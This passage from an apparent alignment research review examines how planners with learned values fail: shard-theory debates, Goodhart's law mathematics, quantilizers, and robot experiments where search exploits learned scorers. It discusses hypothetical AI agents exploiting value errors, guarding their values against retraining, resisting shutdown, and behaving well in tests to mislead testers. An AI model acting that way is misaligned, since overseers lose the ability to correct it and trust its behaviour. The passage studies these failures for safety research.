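Turner says that the code leaves a lot out. (One line also predicts the consequences of the old plan when it should predict those of the new one.) The largest omission is where the five suggestions come from. Much of the safety Turner expects depends on this, because almost any scoring rule is protected if the model suggests only sensible changes, but the rule's flaws will be exposed if the model has learned to suggest whatever the shard rates highly. The code also has no step for deciding whether a suggestion is safe to think about. The agent compares the two ratings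 only after it has evaluated the suggestion, which is too late if the suggestion fools the shard. The code also doesn't show how the shard came to track diamonds.

### Pictures of diamonds and clear quartz

Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, focused on that last omission in a long exchange with Turner. He argued that any useful AI carries out plans that are very unusual among all the plans available to it. Something has to select those plans, and the information about which ones are good comes from people, which in Turner's story means the mother. Shah asked why her efforts would produce value-child and not "almost-value-child", who is drawn to anything difficult, signs up for harder and harder courses and sees his grades fall.

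He gave two examples of how training an agent to make diamonds could go wrong without the agent wanting a high rating. In the first, trainers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, which would teach the agent to favor plans that make pictures. In the second, they might reward the agent for the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which did lead to diamonds during training. The agent would then come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and might one day cover the universe in clear quartz.

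Turner answered that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and that the inference from "imperfect" to "disastrous" is valid only for graders. Suppose a strange influence in a man's brain would take over all his decisions if someone showed him a certain QR code. His life would probably go much the same. People also love their mothers for decades without any exactly correct way of loving them. Turner added that values do the optimizing and are not themselves optimized hard.

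Shah thought this helped his case, since wrong values would then do the optimizing too. He and Turner seem to have had different imperfections in mind. Turner considers weakening or deleting a rule, or adding one for a rare situation, while Shah considers rules that are about the wrong object. Turner's account of candy allows for Shah's kind of error, since he writes that if "flower" replaced "candy" throughout the rules, the person would have a strange habit of eating flowers when hungry. So an agent can probably lose some of its rules about diamonds, but it needs a concept that picks out roughly the right stones. A preference for pink stones is harmless, but a preference for clear ones may not be.

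Considering only a few plans at a time doesn't solve this. Shah pointed out that even if an agent compares just two or three plans, something produced those plans, and they aren't random. In Turner's pseudocode, suppose the shard responds to clear stones and one suggestion is to replace a diamond press with a quartz saw. The predicted number of clear stones goes up, so the agent adopts the change. In the next round it replaces another press, and a series of these small improvements leaves it with a workshop full of saws.

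Even an agent that looks at only five suggestions at a time gets through a great many in a week. If each had the same small chance of leading to something the shard badly overrates, the agent would come across one before long. Turner can reply that the chance varies between suggestions, since he expects an agent that wants diamonds to consider plans far from such extreme errors. This is plausible for an agent with settled habits, but less so for one whose designers want it to come up with ideas nobody has had before.

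Shah also thought Turner was too hard on graders. A grader only has to be robust to the plans its agent can find, and it can look at more than the finished plan. If the plan reads "synthesize this DNA sequence and release it in a pond", a grader can't tell what it is for, but the agent's reasoning might reveal the purpose. A good grader would also reject plans that make the agent much smarter without improving the grader. Shah wanted good graders to oversee training, because without them trainers will keep rewarding pictures of diamonds. He didn't propose building a grader-optimizer on purpose.

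Shah also doubted that only agents with direct values try to avoid errors. The Bill who wants to believe that he has diamonds makes no mistake by his own standards, and he can be careful too. He might worry that after he puts electrodes in his brain, the person enjoying the belief won't really be him, and study consciousness before he goes ahead. Conversely, an AI that values diamonds may discover a process that uses 0.001% less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. Across many factories the saving is huge, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can get and still be a diamond. Shah asked how this differs from searching for errors in its concept of diamonds. Turner answered that the diamond-valuing AI may stumble on such errors but wants to avoid them, while a grader-optimizer seeks them out.

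### Whose errors they are

Byrnes described a programmer who wants an AI to value diamonds as the programmer understands them, but the AI ends up valuing diamonds as *it* understands them. When the AI finds a plan that is good under its own concept but worthless under the programmer's, the programmer sees an edge-case exploit, while the AI sees an excellent, out-of-the-box way to make lots of diamonds. Even an AI that deliberately avoids adversarial inputs won't avoid this plan, because the plan doesn't look adversarial to it. Byrnes wrote that the conflict seems to vanish in Turner's picture only because the programmer is "just off-stage".

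After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a note to the first post explaining that he had used "grader optimization" to mean only optimization in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes, not all optimization that includes a grader. Byrnes drew a similar distinction between doing what seems like a good idea, which everyone does almost by definition, and doing whatever will produce the *feeling* of having good ideas, as a hedonist does. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this distinction.

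This clarification makes the reply narrower and easier to defend. Designers have good reason not to build an agent that wants ratings. But the argument about planners applies even without such an agent, as long as the agent's values overrate some outcomes by the designers' standard and its search reaches those outcomes.

Reflection helps protect an agent from what it would itself count as errors. If a diamond agent predicts that a simulated manipulator would fool it, it has a reason to avoid running the simulation. The example of value-child and his amateur brain surgeon shows that this protection is imperfect, though a smarter value-child would call off the operation.

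The quartz agent is in the same position as the agent that knowingly made liemonds (fake diamonds). Thinking longer about quartz will get it more of what it values, so reflection gives it no reason to stop. Reflection may even make the error last longer. Turner credits value-child with foreseeing how his values might drift and preventing it. An agent that values quartz would guard that value just as carefully, and it would have reason to regard retraining as a threat.

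Someone else had objected to Turner that, from the humans' point of view, the agent is searching for plans on which its values and theirs diverge. Turner replied that this wouldn't be the optimizer's curse, and that having different values isn't the same as seeking out the differences. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for ways to depart from his father's taste. He allowed for exceptions. An AI that values paperclips, among humans who value love, will search for plans that are systematically bad for the humans. He attributed this to instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as resources and control over other people. That may be the right name for the problem, but the designers of the quartz agent would lose their diamonds whether the cause is called instrumental convergence or the optimizer's curse.

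An agent could treat an error by its designers' standard as its own error if it valued what they intended, or valued being open to correction. Reflection would then help with both kinds of error. But someone has to train that value into the agent, and the training could again produce only something close to the intended value. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers an AI that learns to want the approval of a person called Hugh. The AI has been honest in some of the cases where Hugh approves, but Hugh has *expressed* approval in all of them. Byrnes suspects that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because it better predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. Such training would tend to produce evaluation-child. Longer training may not help, since Byrnes also warns, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, that it tends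 to fit an agent's motivations to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors.

### Values that govern actions

Joe Carlsmith gave a different reply in November 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* partly responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AIs strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave a world of no value to people. Carlsmith thinks such drives are quite likely, and he grants that slightly wrong values about long-term outcomes lead to terrible results if an agent optimizes for them hard enough. But he argues that safety can rest mainly on values about the agent's actions.

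An agent with this sort of value checks whether each action involves, say, lying, and rejects the action if it does. It would refuse to lie now even if refusing would predictably lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize lies. Carlsmith wants AIs to reject rogue behavior in this way, such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves out of the developer's control or seizing power. He wants them to follow instructions in the same way. An AI might work hard for years to make its owner money because the owner told it to, without caring about the money for its own sake, and it would shut down if the owner then told it to.

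Carlsmith thinks small errors do less harm in values that guide a search than in values that are its target. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. He compares this to two people, Sally and Bob, who both care a great deal about honesty and agree about nearly every everyday case, but would disagree about some outlandish ones. If Sally is trustworthy in a new situation, Bob probably is too, although his slightly different concept adds some uncertainty. Likewise, an AI that cares about schmonesty may still refuse to tell the lies that matter.

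Part of the reason is that the AI uses the concept to sort actions, which is easier than using it as a target to maximize. To recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs, a system needs a fairly good concept of a cat. To produce the most catlike image possible, it would need a much better one, because any flaw in the concept could lead the search to an image that is wrongly rated as catlike. Carlsmith thinks of honesty as a filter. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action in the world. Even if an AI did search for the most schmonest action, the result might be odd, but there is no particular reason it would involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous in this respect, because power helps with almost any of them.

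Carlsmith says that nobody has yet made a good case that refusals of this kind are fragile. Anyone making that case would have to show that a small change in an agent's criteria, with no effect in training, probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power later. Their argument would also have to fit the evidence that trained systems often generalize fairly well. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would make but still work on most new photographs.

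### A filter next to a strong goal

Carlsmith has substantial reservations of his own. The one he treats as most central in the literature is called the nearest unblocked neighbor. An agent with a long-term goal will look for the best plan that its refusals permit, and that plan may be almost as bad as the ones it refuses. Patches have the same problem. Carlsmith notes that even an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty would face it if the AI had many ways to take over the world and some of them required no lies.

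A goal can put a filter under pressure even if nobody is maximizing the filter. Suppose the diamond agent, now instructed to make money, finds 100 rogue plans that would all earn more than any acceptable plan. Its filter rejects each rogue plan with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the agent will then carry out a rogue plan because it ranks the surviving plans by profit. With a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is still almost 10%. If the agent had found only one rogue plan, the same two filters would fail 1% and 0.1% of the time. So the tolerance for error that Carlsmith describes depends on how many tempting options the agent can find, and searching harder finds more.

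*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* concedes much of this in a footnote, calling such problems "indeed bad" where designers rely on a concept being exactly right to restrain some other pursuit of outcomes. Carlsmith hopes that instruction-following can avoid this problem. If the agent makes money only *because* it follows instructions, then a flaw in its grasp of instructions might weaken the pursuit of money along with the restraint, and the agent would become less useful before it became dangerous. He also counts on outside limits on the agent's options to make takeover difficult and a failed attempt bad for the agent, so that a modest aversion to going rogue could outweigh a modest ambition.

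Another difficulty is how strong to make the refusals. If an AI is only somewhat averse to lying, it may decide that a takeover is worth a lie. If the prohibition is absolute, it may spend all its effort on reducing the tiny probability that something it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith's best guess is that refusals should have a large but finite weight, which designers would have to balance. They would also have to make sure that the AI doesn't build other AIs without its scruples, and that its concept of lying still applies after its picture of the world has changed. An AI that behaves well in tests to mislead its testers would undermine the evidence that these measures work. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligence. Relying on strange drives in AIs smarter than people seems "extremely dangerous" to him, and he wants early AIs to help researchers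 find an alternative.

Byrnes has since worried about what happens when one agent has both sorts of value. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he imagines an AI that wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and also wants to respect social norms. Without ever breaking a norm, it might gradually shift the norms, perhaps unintentionally, until they permitted it to turn everything into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. But Byrnes also argues that an AI with foresight could notice that its conduct was gradually changing people's judgement, and its respect for norms could count against continuing. He adds that somewhere between a desire for pleasure so strong that it overrides everything else and one so weak that it has no effect, there should be a strength that lets the desire matter without taking over. He concludes that the problem is not hopeless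 in principle, but he doesn't know what the right setting is.

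## What the mathematics of selection shows

Choosing plans by score has some statistical effects, whatever the planner values. An overrated plan can still be good. Whether selecting on an imperfect score leads to harm or just to a plan that is less good than its score suggests depends on how large the errors can get and which plans have them.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero, using unbiased estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chooser will expect 0.85, the highest of the three estimates, and get zero. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

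The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. When the true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, it averages 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a faulty simulation in the original paper understated the curse.

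In each of these cases, the chooser would do no better by ignoring the estimates. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decisions are fine, and that the mistake is to expect results as good as the estimates.

The same holds for a simple planner. Suppose the diamond agent considers 1,000 plans, and each plan's score U is its true value V plus an error e. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The best score will be about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the 4.6 is error and the plan is really worth about 2.3. In general, the expected true value of a plan with score U is

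U × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²),

where σ_V and σ_e are the standard deviations of true value and error. A random plan is worth 0 on average and the best of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2, so the agent does much better than chance and somewhat worse than it could. With a million plans, the top score rises to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4. Searching harder increases the disappointment, but it also finds better plans.

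Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average, shrinking noisier estimates more. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this corrects the agent's expectations without changing its choice, but otherwise it can change the choice too. Suppose plans' true values have mean 0 and variance 1. If one plan scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, the shrunken estimates are 2 and 2.4, so the second plan has the higher expected value. But shrinking only corrects errors as judged by the agent's own standard, such as noisy forecasts of how many diamonds a plan will yield.

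### When errors have heavy tails

Selection can do much worse if very large errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, whereas bell curves are light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a planner that picks at random among the plans scoring above some threshold. Suppose that errors in the scores are independent of true value and that true value has no upper limit. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit. If they have heavy tails, and the tail of true value is light enough by comparison, the expected true value eventually falls back toward the average for all plans as the threshold rises.

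The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. When true value and error both follow standard bell curves, a score of 20 is about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to combine a true value of 10 with an error of 10 as it is to combine a true value of 0 with an error of 20. High scores therefore tend to include a large amount of both. When errors are heavy-tailed, a high score is most likely to come from one huge error on an otherwise ordinary plan.

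For example, suppose true value follows the standard bell curve, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Plans that score above 3 have an average true value of about 0.8. The average falls to about 0.5 for scores above 5, 0.1 above 20, and 0.02 above 100. Plans picked at random average 0, so a moderate search helps but an extreme one is barely better than picking at random.

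*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests how selective it may be safe to be when errors have heavy tails. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

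Penalizing an agent for departing from its usual behavior may not solve this. Developers who train language models against a reward model often add such a penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original behavior are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score to any level with almost no penalty. It behaves as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. If one output in 10,000 scores a million, it adds 100 to the average, while true quality stays about the same.

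### Noise and unfamiliar territory

Researchers often discuss these effects as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the search through 1,000 plans. This failure affects every inexact measure, but it is usually mild.

In the extremal kind, selection leads to unusual cases where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose the yield of a diamond press at pressure x is x − 0.05x², and the agent has only seen pressures up to 2. Yield is close to x over that range, so the agent learns the simpler rule "yield = x". At a pressure of 2, it predicts a yield of 2 and gets 1.8. If it then searches for the best pressure on a press that allows up to 20, it chooses 20, predicts a yield of 20 and gets 0. The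 same kind of failure can also occur when the learned rule is correct over the range the agent saw but wrong elsewhere. For example, a rule for how wind speed changes with height near the ground fails above the atmospheric boundary layer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage deals with the regressional kind, but the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it doesn't appear until the system optimizes harder.

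Light-tailed independent error produces regressional Goodhart. Heavy-tailed error is not quite the same as extremal Goodhart, since pure noise can have heavy tails, and the press is an extremal case that fails without any noise. In a learned value function the two would probably occur together, because the largest errors are likely to be on plans unlike anything in training.

The remaining two kinds are causal and adversarial. In the causal kind, changing the measure fails to change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that scores long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the measure, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. When a planner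 finds adversarial inputs to its own value function, no other agent is involved, so the failure is usually extremal despite the term "adversarial inputs".

### Errors that favor bad plans

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails assumes that error is independent of true value. The polished glass example violates this assumption, because the value function makes its largest error on a plan that yields no diamonds.

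Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If true value and error follow bell curves with variances a and b and covariance c, then plans scoring above a high threshold m have an expected true value of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If true value varies more than error does, a + c is always positive and searching harder keeps helping. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, errors vary more and tend to be high where true value is low. The ratio is then −0.25, so a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1. Search can therefore do harm even if true value and error both follow bell curves.

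Heavy-tailed errors can make this worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the largest errors occur mostly on the worst plans. In one version, plans scoring above 20 have an expected true value of less than 0.003. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider errors that average zero and have the same spread at every level of true value. If the tails of these errors are heaviest among the worst plans, searching hard enough drives true value down without limit.

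Unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows the standard bell curve. The value function's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and it scores all other plans exactly. The highest scores then go to ordinary plans with large positive errors. As the search gets harder, the true value of the chosen plan approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a plan at the top of the ordinary range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, since a very hard search will almost never pick the plans worth 3 or 4.

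### Where search starts to hurt

Bakshi and Bose give a condition that requires no assumptions about tails or independence. Their planner generates a set of proposals and gives each a weight p proportional to e^(ηU), where η is the search pressure. At η = 0 all the proposals have equal weight, and as η grows the weight concentrates on the top-scoring ones. If η rises slightly, each plan's weight changes at the rate p(U − Ū), where Ū is the current weighted average score. The weighted average true value therefore changes at the rate

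Σ p(U − Ū)V = Cov(U, V),

where the covariance also uses the current weights. True value rises with search pressure exactly as long as score and true value are positively correlated under those weights.

Suppose the diamond agent has 100 proposals. Fifty are to run the worn press, and each has a score and a true value of 1. Another 49 are to repair the press first, and each has a score and a true value of 3. The last is to fill the tray with glass, which has a score of 6 and a true value of 0.

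| Search pressure η | Average score | Average true value | Weight on the glass plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 1.97 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 2.83 | 2.31 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.62 | 2.03 | 26% |
| 2 | 5.67 | 0.33 | 89% |

When all plans are weighted equally, score and true value have a correlation of 0.84. Under the planner's weights, the correlation falls to about zero by η = 0.6, and further search then lowers true value. The scorer stays the same throughout, but the outcome depends on whether it correctly ranks the plans the planner currently favors, which a test on typical plans may not reveal.

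### A guaranteed gain

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can be sure of gaining in the worst case:

guaranteed gain = learned gain − error spread × distance moved.

The learned gain is the rise in the average score when the planner switches from equal weights to its chosen ones. The error spread is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals. The distance moved measures how unequal the new weights are. It is the square root of the average of (w − 1)², where w is a plan's new weight divided by its old one. If the planner spreads the weight equally over the best k of N proposals, the distance is √(N/k − 1), which is 0 if it keeps them all and about 16 if it keeps only the best of 256.

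The gap between learned gain and true gain equals the average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gap can't exceed the spread of the error times the distance moved. Knowing only the error spread can't give a tighter bound, because the gap is exactly this large when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight.

Suppose 256 proposals have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Choosing at random from the top half gives a learned gain of 0.80 and a guaranteed gain of 0.30. Choosing from the top quarter raises these to 1.27 and 0.40. Taking the highest-scoring proposal raises the learned gain to about 2.8, but the distance moved is about 16, so the guaranteed gain falls to 2.8 − 0.5 × 16, or about −5.2. With a million proposals, the guaranteed gain falls to about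 −495, because the distance moved grows much faster than the top score.

Such losses occur in the worst case, where nearly all the scorer's error falls on the one plan that the planner picks, so a planner shouldn't necessarily expect them. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 256 plans would be a good one. The bound is what someone can guarantee if they know only the size of the errors and not which plans they affect.

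The theorem also defines "mild" optimization exactly. The search with the best guarantee ignores plans that score below a cutoff and weights the others by how far they exceed it. The cutoff is lower when the errors are larger. If the spread of the errors is at least as large as the spread of the scores, not searching at all gives the best guarantee.

Using this rule requires estimating how widely the scorer's errors vary on the planner's own proposals, which the scorer's accuracy on other examples doesn't provide. Bakshi and Bose show that, for a simple linear scorer, the number of human comparisons needed grows in proportion to how much more widely the proposals vary than the examples people compared. The guarantee applies only to selection at a single step, so a planner can still lose over a whole task by looking too few steps ahead.

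### What the score leaves out

Some scores fail because they omit things people care about. Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows that people can lose everything a score omits and still end up slightly better off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when people must end up worse off.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the levels of all four, and the squares of those levels can add up to at most 100. The designers can easily measure only the first two, so they have the system maximize those. If the site starts with levels of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, the system might first move to 5 of each, which gives the highest possible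 total of 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. The loss could be far greater if the last two could fall below zero without using more resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually drives people's well-being below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each extra unit of revenue, for example, then matters less while the well-being sacrificed for it matters more. Second, at least one feature that the score omits must be able to fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on the search algorithm, but it assumes that the optimization runs to completion.

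They also prove that two changes help. If the system can hold all the omitted features at their present levels, raising the score raises true value. Alternatively, people can keep updating the score to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

### Means mistaken for ends

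A score can also include the right things but give too much credit to steps toward them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three situations. If the goal is to make diamonds, these could be an idle laboratory with a reward of 0, a press that is ready to run with a reward of −1 for its upkeep, and a finished diamond with a large reward, say 100. Suppose it takes an average of 1,000 steps to get from the idle laboratory to a ready press. Running the press then produces a diamond and leaves the laboratory idle again.

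An agent with the correct rewards makes stones and earns about 99 every 1,002 steps, or 0.1 per step. If its reward for a ready press is mistakenly 0.2 instead of −1, it can earn 0.2 per step under this incorrect reward by keeping the press ready forever and never running it. That is about twice what making stones would earn, so it never makes a stone. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

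The error is tiny compared with the reward for a stone, but the agent can collect it at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, gives this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Confusion here means that the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the long-term value of each situation.

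Learning from human choices can produce such a mixture. People comparing two short clips of behavior tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The standard method assumes they judge only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons between single steps, the method learns long-term value and treats it as reward. In *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human choices. Players have to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the agent stopped at the top.

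An agent that wanted the promising situation for its own sake would make this mistake. The diamond agent's planning formula avoids it by adding the learned value only once, at the end of a plan. Marklund and colleagues prove the severe outcome only for their three-situation example, but they expect it wherever the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

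### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the damage from errors in the score, even if no one knows where those errors are. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would take, each with its usual probability. It then ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the main result, which is that the expected damage is at most 100 times that of picking directly from the trusted distribution.

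The quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as high. If action i has probability qᵢ under the trusted distribution and pᵢ under the quantilizer, and does harm cᵢ ≥ 0, then Σ pᵢcᵢ ≤ 100 Σ qᵢcᵢ. Suppose a human technician would fill the tray with glass once in 100,000 plans. The quantilizer will do it at most once in 1,000, while a maximizer that rates the glass highest will do it every time.

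This bound holds for any score, even one with heavy-tailed errors. A quantilizer also rules out the trick that defeats a KL penalty, because that trick multiplies the probability of a very rare action by an enormous factor. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes taking the best of N samples as simpler and almost as good, and it has a similar bound because it can't make any action more than N times as likely. If all we know about the harm is that it is low on average under the trusted distribution, no strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

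A hundredfold increase may still be too much, since it could turn a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe into one in 10,000. The bound also applies only to a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 1%, some sequences can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as when a human chooses. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games of this kind, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

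The bound doesn't guarantee any benefit, and it depends entirely on the trusted distribution. For tasks that no human can do, there may be no distribution of safe human actions available. In a comment on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one author wrote that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

### Which assumptions real systems meet

The evidence on tails comes mostly from reward models, not from value functions inside planners. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used one of them to score 16,000 sequences from a language model as well. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text. The highest score it found was about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary output. But they measured the tails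 of the scores, not of the errors, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible text.

Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but this changes what the system values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is less well supported. Other researchers have found that true quality falls when a system optimizes too hard against a reward model, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality, though they allow that other reward models may have heavier tails. Planners with learned values give a more direct reason to expect dependence, because the plans they overrate most may be easily produced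 imitations of what their designers want.

The theorem on omitted features requires a score that gives them no weight. A hand-written measure such as advertising revenue fits this condition well. A network trained on varied human judgements may give some weight to nearly everything people mention, and the theorem doesn't apply to a score that only gets the weights slightly wrong.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that strong optimization is plausibly harmful by default, because good outcomes require narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet. It adds that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful. The first claim goes beyond the mathematics, which shows that harm is possible under many conditions but not how often real systems meet them. The second is right if designers know nothing about how the learned values err on the plans that the search will favor.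 Bakshi and Bose's rule allows designers to stop the search at a safe point if people first rank a sample of the planner's own proposals. This works only if those people can see the errors. If they also mistake the glass for diamonds, their rankings will make the error spread look small, and the rule will allow the search to continue.

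## Experiments on planners that search against learned scores

Search does harm when a learned score overrates the plans the search favors, and only experiments can show how often that happens in a real planner. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robots. In a simulator, researchers can carry out a plan and compare the result with the planner's prediction. In some studies, they also replace the learned score with the correct one.

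### Overestimated values and exploited predictions

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with one version of the problem for decades. Many agents have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high estimates. This amounts to a slow search for such actions, even though the agent doesn't search when it acts, and the actor can end up choosing actions whose reward the critic overestimates.

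Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that a critic's estimates were clearly higher than the reward the agent went on to collect in two simulated walking tasks. The error can also grow during training. When the critic overrates a poor action, the actor takes it more often, and the critic then raises its estimates for the situations that lead to that action. To counter this, they trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates in each update. This can make the estimates too low, but that matters less, because the actor avoids underrated actions and the error doesn't spread. The new agent beat the best earlier methods on all seven tasks in the study.

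Planners can also exploit a world model. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", the network that predicts the results of actions. They trained such a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor and had a planner raise the reactor's output from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The reactor's behavior differed greatly from the predictions, and its pressure exceeded the limit.

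On a simulated two-legged runner, the better optimizer exploited the network's errors more. A planner that followed the network's gradients failed completely, while a cruder one that sampled random plans and refined the best still worked. Neither planner exploited the network's errors when balancing a pole on a cart, where the network was already accurate and the planner had only one force to vary.

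TD-MPC2, a robot-control system, is the closest case to an agent that plans with its own value function. It scores plans with much the same formula as the diamond agent. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high by 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a robot dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

Such errors can persist even though TD-MPC2 learns from the situations its plans lead to. Its value function estimates the return of a separate policy network, which would often lead to different situations. Overrated situations that the planner doesn't visit stay overrated. Lin and colleagues reduced the overestimates by training the policy network to stay close to the actions the planner had taken. This more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks but helped only slightly on a second set of tasks.

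### A robot that searches against human preferences

In those cases the agents were wrong about how much reward they would get or what their actions would do. Bakshi and Bose tested an error in the score itself. They trained a small network on pairs of short clips of a robot, with the better clip in each pair labeled, and used it to score plans. At every step, their planner took the next 20 actions that a cloned policy (a network that imitates recorded behavior) would choose and made 256 random variations of that sequence. It scored the variations, averaged them with more weight on those that scored higher, carried out the first action of the average and planned again. To search harder, the planner put more of the weight on the top-scoring plans.

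The planner tested each candidate in the simulator itself, so its predictions of what each would do were exact. As a control, Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with the task's true reward in place of the learned scorer. Any difference in results is due to the learned scorer.

Crowd workers supplied the labels for two walking robots, a runner and a hopper. For a robot arm, the labels came either from a program that ranked clips by true reward with some random mistakes ("synthetic" labels) or from the two authors, who compared clips side by side in random order. The table shows the average true return, the total reward under the task's own rules.

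| | Runner | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

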